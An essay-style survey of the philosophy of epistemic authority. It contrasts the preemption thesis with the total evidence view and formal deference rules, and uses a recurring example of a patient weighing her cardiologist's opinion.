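In *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, Popowicz illustrates the second step with an authority whose credence in a claim is 0.78. A layperson who also counts her own reasons against the claim will end up below 0.78, even if she gives his word a lot of weight.

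The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that the layperson could give the authority's word so much weight that she always ends up agreeing with him. Hexsel answers that this might work for plain belief and disbelief, but that any weight she gave her own reasons would move her credence at least slightly. That is true if she counts her father's heart attack a second time. But she might realise that the cardiologist already took it into account in arriving at 0.05, and so give it no further weight. She would then agree with him exactly, and she might do so by weighing the reason correctly rather than setting it aside.

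Lackey also suggests that a layperson could copy the authority's credences except when she knows, or is sure, that he is wrong. Hexsel replies that a layperson can hardly ever *know* this, and that being sure is a poor guide, since people are often sure of something only because they know so little about it. The patient's confidence is of this kind, as her 0.9 rests largely on her father's death and her fear.

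Constantin and Grundmann's version is narrower than Zagzebski's. The cardiologist's word defeats only the patient's reasons from within cardiology, so she may still use logic, or what she knows of other doctors' opinions. Grundmann uses this to explain how a layperson can reject some outrageous expert claims. Grundmann also holds that the cardiologist's word defeats her reasons only if she has no reason to think that she has evidence the cardiologist lacks, that he is relying on reasons from outside his field, or that the evidence permits more than one reasonable answer.

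The first of these conditions matters most for the patient. She never told the cardiologist that the pain comes on when she climbs stairs, so his opinion does not defeat that reason, and she may use it. Her father's heart attack is different if the cardiologist asked about her family and wrote it down.

### Losing good reasons

Preemptionists have to explain what happens when a layperson's own reasons were good. Suppose the patient's heart fluttered last year. She noticed that this started after her third coffee of the day and stopped when she gave up coffee, so she concluded that coffee was the cause. Her cardiologist agrees. According to the preemption thesis, she should now believe this because *he* does, and should no longer base the belief on her own observations. Jäger calls this "unhinging proper bases" and thinks it looks like a step backwards. In an earlier article, *Epistemic Authority,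 Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), he argues that the thesis gives its worst results in cases like this, where the layperson and the authority already agree. Some critics also doubt that anyone can stop relying on a reason she still thinks is good.

According to Popowicz, Zagzebski replies that we want both true beliefs and beliefs that reflect all our reasons, but that we cannot always have both, and truth should come first. This may be a good answer when the layperson and the authority disagree, but it is weak here because the patient could keep her observations about the coffee as reasons without giving up any true belief.

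Grundmann answers that even a layperson who is right may have got there by luck or poor reasoning, so it is safer for her to rely on the expert. This explains why the cardiologist's word should be her *main* support, but not why it should be her only support. Katherine Dormandy, whom Jäger cites, argues that the authority's word supports a belief better when combined with a good reason of one's own. That is clearly right if the cardiologist had not taken the layperson's reason into account. If he had, her reason may add nothing to what he told her, and the preemptionist can say that she loses nothing by setting it aside.

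She may still lose some understanding. Jäger points out that good teachers want pupils to see which of their own reasons were good and where they went wrong, rather than throw those reasons out and adopt the teacher's view. Grundmann proposes that a learner should first believe the expert, and then practise the reasoning without relying on it, to see whether it leads her to what he told her. Once it regularly does, she has become an expert and can rely on her own reasoning. This is a workable way to learn, but it is hard to see why a pupil who already follows part of a proof must become an expert before that part supports her belief.

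### The comet that the layperson cannot see

Laypeople sometimes have evidence that the authority lacks. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot worked out that he should cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him that 5,500 feet was enough and gave him a different route. Bocheński asked why, but the instructor got into his plane without answering. Bocheński followed him, though he couldn't tell whether the instructor had thought about his reasons.

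In other cases the layperson's evidence is plainly better. Constantin and Grundmann discuss an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye on a certain evening. A layperson goes out at the right time, under a clear sky, and sees no comet. It would be absurd for her to set aside what she sees because the astronomer knows more about comets.

Constantin and Grundmann agree, but deny that this is an exception to preemption. In their view, a field of expertise consists of the questions that experts have better methods for answering than laypeople do. The astronomer is far better than the layperson at calculating where the comet will be, but doesn't have better eyesight. Once the layperson can settle the question by looking, it no longer falls within the astronomer's field, and the layperson may weigh all her reasons.

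Jäger replies that this argument has an absurd consequence. Suppose the layperson looks up and *does* see the comet. She has used the same method, which is still as good as the astronomer's, so the question again falls outside the astronomer's field. The astronomer would then lose her authority on the question because a layperson had confirmed her prediction. In general, experts would lose their authority over any prediction as soon as laypeople could check it for themselves.

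Constantin and Grundmann could answer part of this by saying that the astronomer may be an authority on tonight's sky only until tonight, when everyone can look up. Jäger himself says that authority can change over time. She would not be discredited, because people would still have good reason to believe her next prediction. But this answer makes preemption a much weaker demand, and their opponents could accept most of it. A layperson may now keep her own reasons whenever her method is at least as good as the expert's, and she has to judge for herself when it is.

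The patient's case differs from the comet case because she has no way of finding the cause of her chest pain that is as reliable as an ECG and a blood test. The comet case would support her in disagreeing with the cardiologist only if he told her that she was not in pain, since she can judge that better than he can.

### What the patient may do

Preemptionists hold that the patient can give the cardiologist's word a good deal of weight and still fail to treat him as an authority. Suppose she sets his word against her father's death and her own strong impression, and lowers her credence from 0.9 to 0.5. Zagzebski says that the preemption thesis describes what it *means* to take someone as an epistemic authority. By weighing his word against reasons that it should have replaced, the patient has stopped treating him as one, even if she thinks she has shown him proper respect.

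On this view, the patient has very little room to think that her cardiologist is excellent but wrong about her, so knowingly disagreeing with him is nearly the same as rejecting his authority. If she still believes that he is the better judge and has considered everything she knows, she has no usable reason left for her own view. If she keeps it anyway, she is either being irrational or has quietly stopped regarding him as the better judge.

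It is sometimes possible to disagree with an authority without rejecting their authority. On Constantin and Grundmann's version of the view, a patient can go on thinking that her heart may be at fault while fully accepting her doctor's authority, as long as he hasn't heard that the pain comes on when she climbs stairs. Once she has told him, and he has considered it and still puts the chance of a heart problem at 0.05, she should adopt his figure.

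Part of this verdict follows from how Zagzebski defines authority. Jäger allows that she may define the term as she likes, but thinks her definition leaves out an important kind of authority. Suppose the patient hears the cardiologist out and lowers her credence from 0.9 to 0.08, keeping a little extra worry because of her father. She has given up nearly all her confidence in her own view of her pain on his word alone, so it would be strange to say that she had rejected his authority.

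## The view that an authority's belief is weighed with your other evidence

The patient who ended up at 0.08 treated her cardiologist's opinion as very strong evidence and her father's heart attack as weak evidence against it. Many critics of preemption think she was right to weigh the two. They hold the total evidence view, on which an authority's belief is often the best evidence a layperson will ever have, but she should still weigh it with everything else she knows.

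Dougherty (2014), in *Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith*, compares this to working out a student's final grade. Suppose Maria, an expert whose opinion deserves twice as much weight as yours, is 0.8 confident of a claim and you are 0.9 confident. You count her figure twice and yours once, which gives about 0.83. If her opinion deserved only a tenth more weight than yours, the result would be about 0.85, almost halfway between the two. By this method, the patient who moved from 0.9 to 0.08 gave her cardiologist's opinion about 27 times as much weight as her own.

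Dougherty's main objection to preemption is that authority comes in degrees. Zagzebski says that a small difference between two people will probably not make one an authority for the other. So if the difference grows, there must be a point at which the layperson stops using her own reasoning altogether, even though the other person has become only slightly better. If she weighs the two opinions instead, her own counts for gradually less as the gap widens.

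### Advisers and authorities

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey distinguishes two ways of thinking about experts. An *authority's* word settles the matter and replaces the layperson's other reasons, while an *adviser's* word is evidence that the layperson must assess. Lackey thinks we should always treat experts as advisers, and gives the example of a trial. Each side may call its own experts, and the jurors weigh the experts' testimony against the rest of the evidence. The jurors would have little left to do if an expert's word replaced all their other reasons.

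An adviser has to be reliable, but she should also be able to explain herself and answer questions. Lackey imagines Matilda, a cancer specialist whose patient's test results arrive on her day off. A competent colleague reads them and only has time to tell her that the patient has pancreatic cancer, which she then tells the patient. Lackey thinks Matilda may well know this but should not assert it as the patient's specialist, because she couldn't answer any questions about it. If an expert's word were the whole reason for believing her, "Because I said so" would be an adequate reply to those questions.

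This is a good account of what doctors owe their patients, but it is less useful for working out what Matilda's patient should believe. If he knew that a competent colleague had read the scans, he would be foolish to doubt the diagnosis just because Matilda couldn't explain it.

One might object that a layperson cannot assess advice. Someone who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue may have no idea how to judge the answer. Lackey replies that he can still have evidence about the scientist, such as her training and record, and that this evidence may be so strong that he is almost bound to believe her. She compares experts to personal trainers, who sometimes just watch and sometimes almost do the exercises for the client. This reply seems right, but it makes the adviser model less distinctive than it sounds, because a layperson who knows nothing about gunshot residue will do the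 same thing on either model.

### Irrational communities

Lackey's first objection to Zagzebski concerns people who grow up among white supremacists or in a cult. A woman raised among white supremacists could easily judge that their leaders' beliefs would survive her own reflection better than beliefs she worked out herself, because she reflects with beliefs she learned from them. The more isolated the group is, the more easily its teachings will survive. For Zagzebski, the woman's judgement is enough to justify her in treating the leaders as authorities, so Lackey concludes that Zagzebski would have to call her racist beliefs rational.

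Jäger points out that the objection works only if believing someone to be an authority is enough to make him one. If an authority must really be in a better position to know, the leaders do not qualify, and nobody has to defer to them. But the woman thinks her leaders are recognised authorities, so if she tries to follow the rule, she will still defer to them.

The total evidence view doesn't help her immediately either. If everything she has heard supports what the leaders teach, she can weigh it all carefully and still reach their conclusions. The difference appears when she learns something new. Suppose she takes a job in another town and finds that her colleagues are nothing like what she was told. If she weighs her evidence, this discovery counts against the leaders from the first day. If their word has replaced her own reasons, the discovery doesn't count against what they told her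 unless it first makes her doubt that they are authorities.

### The predatory expert

In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey (2021) raises a further objection to both the original and revised forms of preemption. A predatory expert uses his authority over laypeople to abuse them. Hexsel recounts one of Lackey's examples, an American gynaecologist who sexually assaulted thousands of patients over thirty years. Jäger mentions Larry Nassar, the national medical coordinator for USA Gymnastics, who abused at least 265 girls and young women.

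A doctor who assaults patients during examinations exploits their habit of taking a doctor's word about medicine. When a patient says that something seems wrong, he tells her that the procedure is standard practice. Whether it is standard is a medical question. If his word replaces her own reasons on medical questions, as preemption requires, her sense that no examination should be like this no longer counts. And if the procedure is standard, it seems to follow that he is not assaulting her, so she would have to disbelieve what is happening to her.

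Constantin and Grundmann's revised version exempts reasons that lie outside the expert's field or that he seems to have overlooked, but Lackey thinks this doesn't help. The patient's doubts are about what gynaecologists normally do, which is within the field, and the expert can hardly have overlooked them, since she has just told him.

Hexsel defends the revised version by pointing out that the doctor is lying. The rule tells laypeople to adopt what an authority *believes*, and he does not believe that the procedure is standard. If the assault has already begun, the patient also has good reason to doubt his sincerity. The case is harder if he reassures her beforehand. Hexsel thinks she can then reason, without any medical knowledge, that he would call the procedure standard whether or not he meant to assault her, so his reassurance is no evidence that he has no such intention.

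A patient could reason as this defence suggests at every appointment, even with an honest doctor. If she may always do so, a doctor's reassurance never replaces her own reasons about whether a procedure is proper. If she may do so only when she is suspicious, she is probably suspicious because the examination differed from what she thought it should be, and preemption tells her to set that reason aside. Lackey's objection therefore survives. If the patient instead weighed the doctor's reassurance with her other evidence, her unease would count. This would not guarantee her safety, because she might trust the doctor enough to dismiss her unease.

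### Why two reasons can be better than one

Suppose you watch an interview and see that the guest is furious, although he is smiling and making jokes. A friend who is an expert on facial expressions later analyses the recording and reaches the same conclusion. Forrai uses this case against preemption in *Episztemikus tekintély*, a Hungarian article on epistemic authority. It would be strange to believe that the guest was furious only because your friend says so, when you saw it yourself.

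Dormandy explains in terms of probability what you would lose. As Jäger presents her argument, a layperson has two reasons to believe a claim *p*. One, *a*, is that an authority believes it, and the other, *r*, is a reason of her own. The two are consistent, neither follows from the other, and neither makes the other less likely. Dormandy argues that *p* is then more probable given both reasons than given the authority's belief alone:

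Pr(*p* | *a* and *r*) > Pr(*p* | *a*)

The figures from the track-record argument show how large the difference can be. The cardiologist is right 90 per cent of the time, the patient is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 66 questions out of 100 and are both right on 63 of these, so when they agree, the cardiologist is right about 95 per cent of the time. They disagree on the other 34, and the cardiologist is right on 27 of those, or about 79 per cent.

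She should accept his answer whether or not they agree, because it is much more likely to be right than wrong. She will then be right on 90 questions out of 100, the same as if she ignored her own opinion. But her opinion should change how confident she is. Suppose she thinks a further test is worth having only if there is more than a 15 per cent chance that he is wrong. If she ignores her own opinion, she will always put that chance at 10 per cent and never ask for the test. If she takes it into account, she will put the chance at 5 per cent when they agree and 21 per cent when they disagree, so she will ask for the test whenever they disagree.

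So a layperson who weighs the evidence properly need not have a worse track record than one who preempts. Lackey describes experiments that Zagzebski cites against this. A light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red the rest, and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time. People choose green only about 75 per cent of the time, so they are right about 62 per cent of the time. Zagzebski concludes that once we have identified an expert we should follow her every time, as the rats follow the green light. But the people in these experiments did worse because they weighed the evidence badly. Anyone who weighed it properly would also predict green every time, because green is always more likely.

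The same figures show a limit to Dougherty's method. If the cardiologist is 90 per cent sure that a heart is sound and the patient is 70 per cent sure, any average of the two will fall between 70 and 90. But if their errors are independent, their agreement should make her about 95 per cent sure, which is more than either was alone. Averaging is better suited to two people who have judged the same evidence, as Dougherty and Maria have in his example.

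Keeping your own reasons also protects you if the authority turns out to be a fraud. Forrai doubts that this counts against preemption, because a layperson who loses faith in an authority can go back to her old reasons, which Zagzebski never asked her to forget. That reply is fair, but Lackey also worries about evidence the layperson never collected because she thought she didn't need it. After relying on one person's word for twenty years, she may have very few reasons of her own to go back to.

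### Counting the same reason twice

Preemptionists reply that the authority has usually considered the layperson's reasons already. If the cardiologist took the father's heart attack into account when he arrived at 0.05, the patient would count it twice by adding it to his opinion. Even if she can't ask him, she should presume that he knew of it, since he is better informed than she is. Forrai accepts this presumption but notes that it no longer holds when the patient has good reason to think the cardiologist didn't know.

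Jäger answers that the daughter can add something new without counting anything twice. She learns from the cardiologist that an expert who considered her father's heart attack reached a certain conclusion, which is more than the fact that he had one. Forrai adds that when two people reach the same conclusion from the same data, their agreement is itself evidence. People who make mistakes usually make different ones, so if two people add up the same column of figures and get the same total, each can be more confident of it.

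Both replies are correct, but they don't show that the patient's opinion always adds something. Whether it does depends on how often she and the cardiologist are wrong about the same questions. Suppose she is still right about 70 questions out of 100, but is also wrong about three quarters of the questions that he gets wrong, perhaps because the same symptoms mislead them both. She then agrees with him three quarters of the time, whether he is right or wrong. This means he is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not they agree, so she might as well ignore her own opinion.

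This gives preemptionists much of what they want. If the patient's opinion rests only on her father's heart attack, and the cardiologist has considered that, her opinion probably adds very little to his. The stairs are different because he reached 0.05 without knowing about them.

Bocheński, the trainee pilot whose instructor dismissed his route, didn't know which of these positions he was in. On the total evidence view, he should have asked himself how likely it was that the instructor had already considered his reasons. An instructor who knew the route by heart had probably thought about altitude, so it was reasonable to follow him, but the instructor's refusal to answer left Bocheński some reason to doubt. Forrai separates cases like this from those where the layperson and the authority can talk freely. The patient, unlike Bocheński, can tell her cardiologist about the stairs and ask whether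 it makes a difference.

### Evidence that you cannot assess

The patient may also be right less than 70 per cent of the time. If she did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions about hearts, and her errors were independent of the cardiologist's, she would agree with half of his right answers and half of his wrong ones. He would then be right 90 per cent of the time whether or not she agreed, and her opinion would deserve no weight.

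Worsnip makes the related point that you need not use evidence you are not competent to assess. Suppose the cardiologist shows the patient her ECG and she notices a dip in the line. She has no idea whether dips are good or bad, so it is reasonable for her to leave the ECG to him. But she does in a sense have this evidence, and if the total evidence view required her to use everything she had, she would apparently have to form her own opinion of the dip.

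This explains much of the appeal of preemption without making it a general rule. A layperson can ignore the ECG because she can't read it, not because an authority has spoken. But she can notice that a pain comes on when she climbs stairs, even if she doesn't know what it means.

Dougherty thinks you should give your own reasoning some weight, though perhaps a minute amount, unless you are certain that you have no idea what you are doing, and he doubts that anyone should be certain of anything. He suspects that preemptionists have confused the case in which you have already reasoned about a question with one in which you learn, before thinking about it, that someone else knows far more. Investigating may then be a waste of time, but this practical reason not to start isn't a reason to ignore what you have already found out.

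A preemptionist could accept all of this and still share Huemer's doubt that ordinary people will give their own judgment only a minute amount of weight. Grundmann, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, partly blames conspiracy thinking and distrust of experts on the ideal that everyone should use their own critical thinking without restriction. If the patient knows that she exaggerates every twinge, she may do better to ignore her own impressions of her heart than to try to weigh them properly, but it wouldn't follow that they are worthless as evidence.

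### Understanding, and the authority's own character

So far the aim has been accurate belief. Jäger thinks authorities can also give us understanding, meaning a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together, including the strength of the reasons for and against a claim. His model is Socrates, who could help people understand a subject even when he did not know the answer himself. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* contrasts this "Socratic" approach with Zagzebski's, which Jäger calls "Hobbesian".

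A Socratic cardiologist would help the patient think about her father's heart attack instead of telling her to disregard it. He might explain that a father's heart attack at 45 is much more worrying than one at 80, and ask how old hers was. She could then see for herself how much it mattered, and would know what to make of it if her brother had a heart attack next year. A patient who had only replaced her reasons with the doctor's word might have the same credence, but she would have to ask him again. This is a strong reason to keep thinking about your own reasons. But it doesn't show that your credence should differ from the authority's, because you can share his credence and also understand why he is right.

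Sarah Wright argues in *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) that preemption is closer to a vice than a virtue, because it closes people's minds to their own reasons. According to Jäger, she also thinks it would lead authorities to reason that, because they believe something, their belief replaces any reasons other people offer against it.

Jäger replies that preemption doesn't imply this. At most, the cardiologist could dismiss reasons from people who know less than he does, and he would still have to listen to his colleagues. That is true, but he would still miss something. Jäger himself observes that students' naive questions can reveal gaps in a teacher's thinking, at least in subjects such as philosophy, politics and religion. The same can happen in medicine. If the patient asks why her pain stops whenever she reaches the top of the stairs,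 a cardiologist who thinks laypeople have nothing to teach him about hearts may overlook the information in her question.

Wright nevertheless keeps a restricted form of preemption. Lackey replied in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that we should never believe preemptively, but she also denied that we should always add an authority's reasons to our own. The father's heart attack illustrates why this second point matters.

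### How far the patient may dissent

On the total evidence view, the patient may disagree with her cardiologist about this pain and still treat him as an authority, provided that she has given his word its full weight. This condition is demanding. The patient who heard him out and lowered her credence from 0.9 to 0.5, for example, counted his opinion slightly less than her own by Dougherty's method. Zagzebski would say that she has stopped treating him as an authority. The same is true on the total evidence view, because nobody who thought him a far better judge of hearts would give his opinion so little weight.

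The patient who went down to 0.08 is in a much better position. If the cardiologist had already considered her father's heart attack, she has probably counted it twice and should be nearer to 0.05. That is a small mistake in weighing her evidence, and it would be odd to call it a rejection of his authority.

She can disagree with him by more than this if she has evidence that he lacks. Suppose pain on the stairs is four times as likely if her heart is at fault as if it is sound, whatever else he already knew. His 0.05 is odds of 1 to 19 that her heart is at fault. Her evidence raises the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of about 0.17. She now thinks he was much too confident and has a good reason to ask for another test, but she still thinks he is probably right. For her to think it equally likely that he is wrong, the pain would have to be nineteen times as likely if her heart is at fault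 as if it is sound.

Laypeople sometimes have evidence that strong. If the laboratory called to say it had given the cardiologist someone else's results, the patient could reasonably dismiss most of what he had told her about her pain and take the correct results straight back to him.

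## The view that deference is a rule for setting probabilities

The patient can use her pain on the stairs to revise the cardiologist's 0.05 only if she knows how much more likely such pain is if her heart is the problem than if it isn't. She doesn't know this, but he does. Philosophers who use probability theory to study belief think she can defer to him on this too. They treat deference as a rule for setting her credences by his.

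### The basic rule

Let *H* be the claim that the pain comes from her heart, *D*(*H*) the cardiologist's credence in it, and Pr(*H*) her own. The rule is:

Pr(*H* | *D*(*H*) = *x*) = *x*

The upright bar means "given that". Given that he is 5 per cent confident that her heart is at fault, she should be 5 per cent confident too, and the same goes for any other figure. Her earlier credence does not appear in the formula, so it makes no difference whether it was 0.9 or 0.1.

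The rule also constrains her credence before she hears from him. If she thinks he is equally likely to say 0.05 or 0.25, her credence should already be 0.15, the average of the two. If her credence is 0.9 and she is sure he will say something below 0.3, she is already failing to defer to him.

In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule of this form for a person's own future beliefs. According to his reflection principle, your credence today that it will rain, given that your credence tomorrow will be 0.25, should be 0.25. Haim Gaifman, in 1988 work on the probabilities of probabilities, introduced the term "expert" for whatever a person defers to in this way. An expert in this sense can be something other than a person. *Deference Done Right* (Pettigrew and Titelbaum 2014) lists highly rational agents, objective chances, and our own present and future credences among the things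 we might defer to.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) applies the rule to advisers. He treats his local weather forecaster as an expert about the weather, since his credence in rain, given that hers is 0.6, is also 0.6. In this technical sense, treating someone as an expert means letting your credences follow theirs, whether or not they rank high in any field.

### More information and better judgement

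Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguishes two grounds for deference. A *database expert* deserves it because she has more information, and an *analyst expert* because she is good at judging how one fact bears on another. A nurse who has seen a patient's blood result, but can interpret it no better than the patient could, is a database expert for that patient. A retired cardiology professor who has never seen the patient's file is an analyst expert, and the patient's own cardiologist is both.

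Elga uses a similar distinction to explain why the reflection principle sometimes fails. Bob expects that at midnight he will be drunk and certain that he can drive perfectly. He shouldn't adopt that belief now, because his future self will have bad judgement. Joe had sushi for breakfast and expects to have forgotten this in a year. He shouldn't start doubting today that he had sushi, because his future self will have less information.

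Joe's case has a simple remedy, which also works for advisers. Suppose Elga has secretly been seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent. He should not adopt her figure, but he can adopt the one she would give if she knew about the clouds. Elga calls an adviser to whom you defer in this way a *guru*. If *e* is the information you have and she lacks, the rule becomes:

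Pr(*H* | her credences are *D*) = *D*(*H* | *e*)

Suppose the patient's brother sees the same cardiologist, who puts his risk of narrowed heart arteries at 30 per cent. On the way home, the brother remembers that his jaw aches whenever he runs. He didn't mention this to the cardiologist, and he doesn't know whether it matters. The cardiologist believes such an ache is three times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it.

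By the cardiologist's estimate, of a hundred men who look just like the brother on the evidence he had, 30 have the disease and 70 do not. If 60 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second have an aching jaw, then 18 men with the disease and 14 without it have the ache. So 18 of the 32 men with the ache, about 56 per cent, have the disease. Any other pair of percentages in the ratio of three to one would give the same answer, because that ratio multiplies the odds by three, from 3 to 7 to 9 to 7.

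The brother should therefore be about 56 per cent confident that he has the disease, although the cardiologist told him 30. He disagrees with the cardiologist's stated figure but still defers completely to the cardiologist's judgement. He would not be deferring if he relied on his own hunch that the ache was ten times as likely with the disease as without it. That hunch would raise his confidence to 81 per cent, and much of the rise would rest on a layman's opinion.

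The brother has to find out what the cardiologist would make of the ache, most obviously by ringing him. Until he does, the stated figure may be close to the best estimate he can make. Suppose he thinks the cardiologist is equally likely to say that the ache is three times as likely with the disease as without it, or the reverse. The first answer would put the risk at 56 per cent and the second at 12.5, so for now his estimate should be the average, about 34 per cent.

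### Experts who are unsure of their own credences

The basic rule can be impossible to follow if the expert isn't sure what his own credences are. Suppose the cardiologist's credence that the patient's heart is sound is 0.95, but he has never thought about how confident he is, and he is only 70 per cent sure that the figure is 0.95. If the patient learns all his credences, she becomes certain that the figure is 0.95. But the rule requires her to be only 70 per cent confident of this, because he is.

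In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call an expert *modest* if the expert is not certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to. They show that someone can follow the basic rule only if they are sure that the expert is not modest. This result is awkward because a cardiologist who wonders whether he has read the evidence correctly is no less worth listening to.

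Several philosophers, Hall and Elga among them, have revised the reflection principle to deal with this. On the revised version, you adopt the credences the expert would have if the expert learned what their own credences were:

Pr(*H* | the expert's credences are *D*) = *D*(*H* | the expert's credences are *D*)

If the cardiologist learned that his credence was 0.95, he too would be certain of it, and the conflict would disappear. The revision treats a modest expert as a guru who lacks information about himself.

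Dorst and colleagues accept the revised principle but argue that it is too weak. They give a deliberately artificial counterexample. Suppose a blockage is in either the left or the right artery, and whichever side it is on, a certain doctor is 80 per cent confident that it is on the other. He knows that he leans the wrong way, but he isn't sure which way he is leaning. A patient who thinks the two sides equally likely satisfies the revised principle with respect to this doctor. If she learns that he favours the right, she can infer that the blockage is on the left, and he would infer the same if he learned it about himself. But she shouldn't let him choose where to operate, because he would choose the wrong side.

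### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues therefore start from decisions. They propose that you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather use the expert's credences than your own. They then work out what your credences must be like for you to have this preference.

A natural first attempt is to replace "equal to" in the basic rule with "at least". Given that the expert's credence in a claim is at least *t*, yours should be at least *t*:

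Pr(*H* | *D*(*H*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

The backward doctor does not meet the new condition. Given that he is at least 80 per cent confident that the blockage is on the left, the patient's credence that it is on the left is 0. A modest expert can meet the condition. Suppose another doctor is 90 per cent confident of the left when the blockage is on the left, and 80 per cent confident of the right when it is on the right. A patient who learns that this doctor's credence in the left is 0.9 can infer that the blockage is on the left, so her own credence rises to 1. The new condition allows this, although the basic rule forbids it.

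Decisions can depend on several possibilities at once, however, and the condition covers only one claim at a time. Dorst and colleagues found a set of figures that brings out the gap, which they present as a bet and which would work equally well for an operation. Suppose the operation would gain a patient 29 good months if she has disease A, but cost her 3 months if she has B and 13 if she has C. Her credences in the three are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so on average she expects to lose about a quarter of a month. What her doctor thinks depends on which disease she has:

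| Disease she has | Doctor's credence in A | In B | In C | Months the doctor expects her to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The patient satisfies the condition for every claim about which disease she has. But whatever the doctor's credences turn out to be, he will favour an operation that she expects to harm her, so she would rather decide for herself.

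*Total Trust*, the condition that Dorst and colleagues finally adopt, closes this gap by covering estimates of any quantity. An estimate is an average of the possible values, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Write *E*(*X*) for your estimate of a quantity *X* and *F*(*X*) for the expert's. Total Trust requires that, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*:

*E*(*X* | *F*(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

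Given that the expert's estimate is at least a certain amount, yours should be at least that amount. The patient breaks this rule because she still expects a loss even though she knows that the doctor expects a gain of at least 0.3 months.

Dorst and colleagues prove that three descriptions of your attitude to an expert are equivalent, so that if one of them is true of you, all of them are:

1. You totally trust the expert: *E*(*X* | *F*(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*, for every *X* and *t*.
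2. You would let the expert decide: *E*(*S*) ≥ *E*(*O*), for every option *O* in every decision, where *S* is the policy of doing whatever the expert's credences favour.
3. You expect the expert to be more accurate: *E*(*I*(*F*(*X*))) ≤ *E*(*I*(*E*(*X*))), for every *X* and every reasonable measure of inaccuracy *I*, with equality only if you are sure that your estimates match.

One measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth, where lower scores are better. If a claim is true, a credence of 0.9 scores 0.01 and a credence of 0.5 scores 0.25. A measure counts as reasonable here if everyone who uses it expects their own estimate to score better than any other specific number. You can still expect the expert's estimate to be more accurate than yours, because you don't yet know what number it is.

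The proof needs all the reasonable measures of accuracy together. Dorst and colleagues give an example in which someone expects the expert to be closer to the truth about every quantity, as measured by squared distance, but still does not trust the expert. So a philosopher who thinks, as some do, that squared distance is the only correct measure must accept that a person can expect an expert to be more accurate and still sensibly prefer to make some decisions alone.

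All this concerns experts to whom you defer on everything, but people usually defer on particular questions. You can then trust an expert without matching her credence, even if she knows what her own credences are. In another example adapted from the same paper, a doctor screens 100 people for a disease that half of them have. She is correctly certain that 25 have it and that another 25 don't. She is 60 per cent confident about each of the other 50, of whom only 25 have it. If you know this and she tells you that she is 60 per cent confident that you have the disease, your own credence that you have it should be 50 per cent.

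You would still do better to let her decide than to decide without her. Suppose a treatment is worth giving only to people whose chance of having the disease is above 55 per cent. Knowing only that half the people have it, you would treat nobody. She would treat 75 people, of whom 50, or two thirds, have the disease. *local trust*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a similar adviser called Alice, who is overconfident whenever she is 75 per cent sure. Whatever the stakes, you would do at least as well on average by letting Alice decide before you hear what she thinks.

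### Preemption and total evidence, judged by accuracy

The philosopher Bokros uses accuracy to decide between preemption and the total evidence view. Bokros assumes that all that matters is having credences close to the truth, so understanding and open-mindedness count only if they bring you closer. An authority on a claim is then someone you expect to be more accurate about it than you would be on your own. Preemption becomes the basic rule. A patient who follows it will be exactly as accurate as her cardiologist, and Bokros argues that a patient who departs from it will be less accurate on average.

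Keren suggested that the patient might do better by suspending judgement whenever she and the cardiologist disagree. This suggestion had some merit when the choice was between believing and not believing, but it has much less when we measure accuracy by squared distance. In the earlier example, the cardiologist was right in 27 of the 34 disagreements. Suppose he is 90 per cent confident in each answer. If the patient adopts his credence, her average inaccuracy in these cases is about 0.17. If she suspends judgement by setting her credence at 0.5, it is 0.25. Lowering her credence in his answer to 0.79 would reduce her inaccuracy to 0.16, slightly better than his, but only because her opinion in that example was independent evidence that he had not used.

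Bokros also rejects Lackey's suggestion that you follow the authority unless you are certain he is wrong. If you could reliably spot his mistakes, you would be the better judge of those claims, and he ought to defer to you.

Bokros accepts that gurus are an exception but thinks that laypeople can seldom use this exception. For example, an amateur detective might find a clue that the police have missed. It seems to point to a new suspect, but it might fit the inspector's theory once combined with files he has never seen. He would do best to hand over the clue and defer to the inspector once she has considered it. This is good advice, but the exception probably applies more often in medicine than Bokros allows. Patients often leave out details, such as an aching jaw, and a doctor can usually say at once how much they matter.

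The patient may also be unsure whether the cardiologist really is the better judge. Bokros proposes that she should then average his credence and her own, weighting his by her confidence that he is. If she is 95 per cent sure of it, her new credence should be:

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0925

By this formula, the patient who settled on 0.08 was about 96 per cent sure of the authority. Bokros concludes that preemption is correct only for someone who is completely certain of an authority, and that the total evidence view is correct for almost everyone else.

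This supports the total evidence view less than it seems to. A preemptionist can say that the patient's remaining doubt is about whether the cardiologist is an authority, and that preemption applies only to the extent that she takes him to be one. Accuracy also depends only on her final credence, not on her grounds for it. A patient who sets aside her father's heart attack and one who weighs it properly can both arrive at 0.05, so we cannot use accuracy to judge which of them reasoned correctly.

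### What keeping a different credence shows

Suppose the patient's credence is 0.9 and stays there after she learns that the cardiologist's is 0.05. Unless she made a mistake in revising her beliefs, her credence conditional on his being 0.05 was already 0.9. So she was not treating him as an expert on this question, even if she says he is well qualified.

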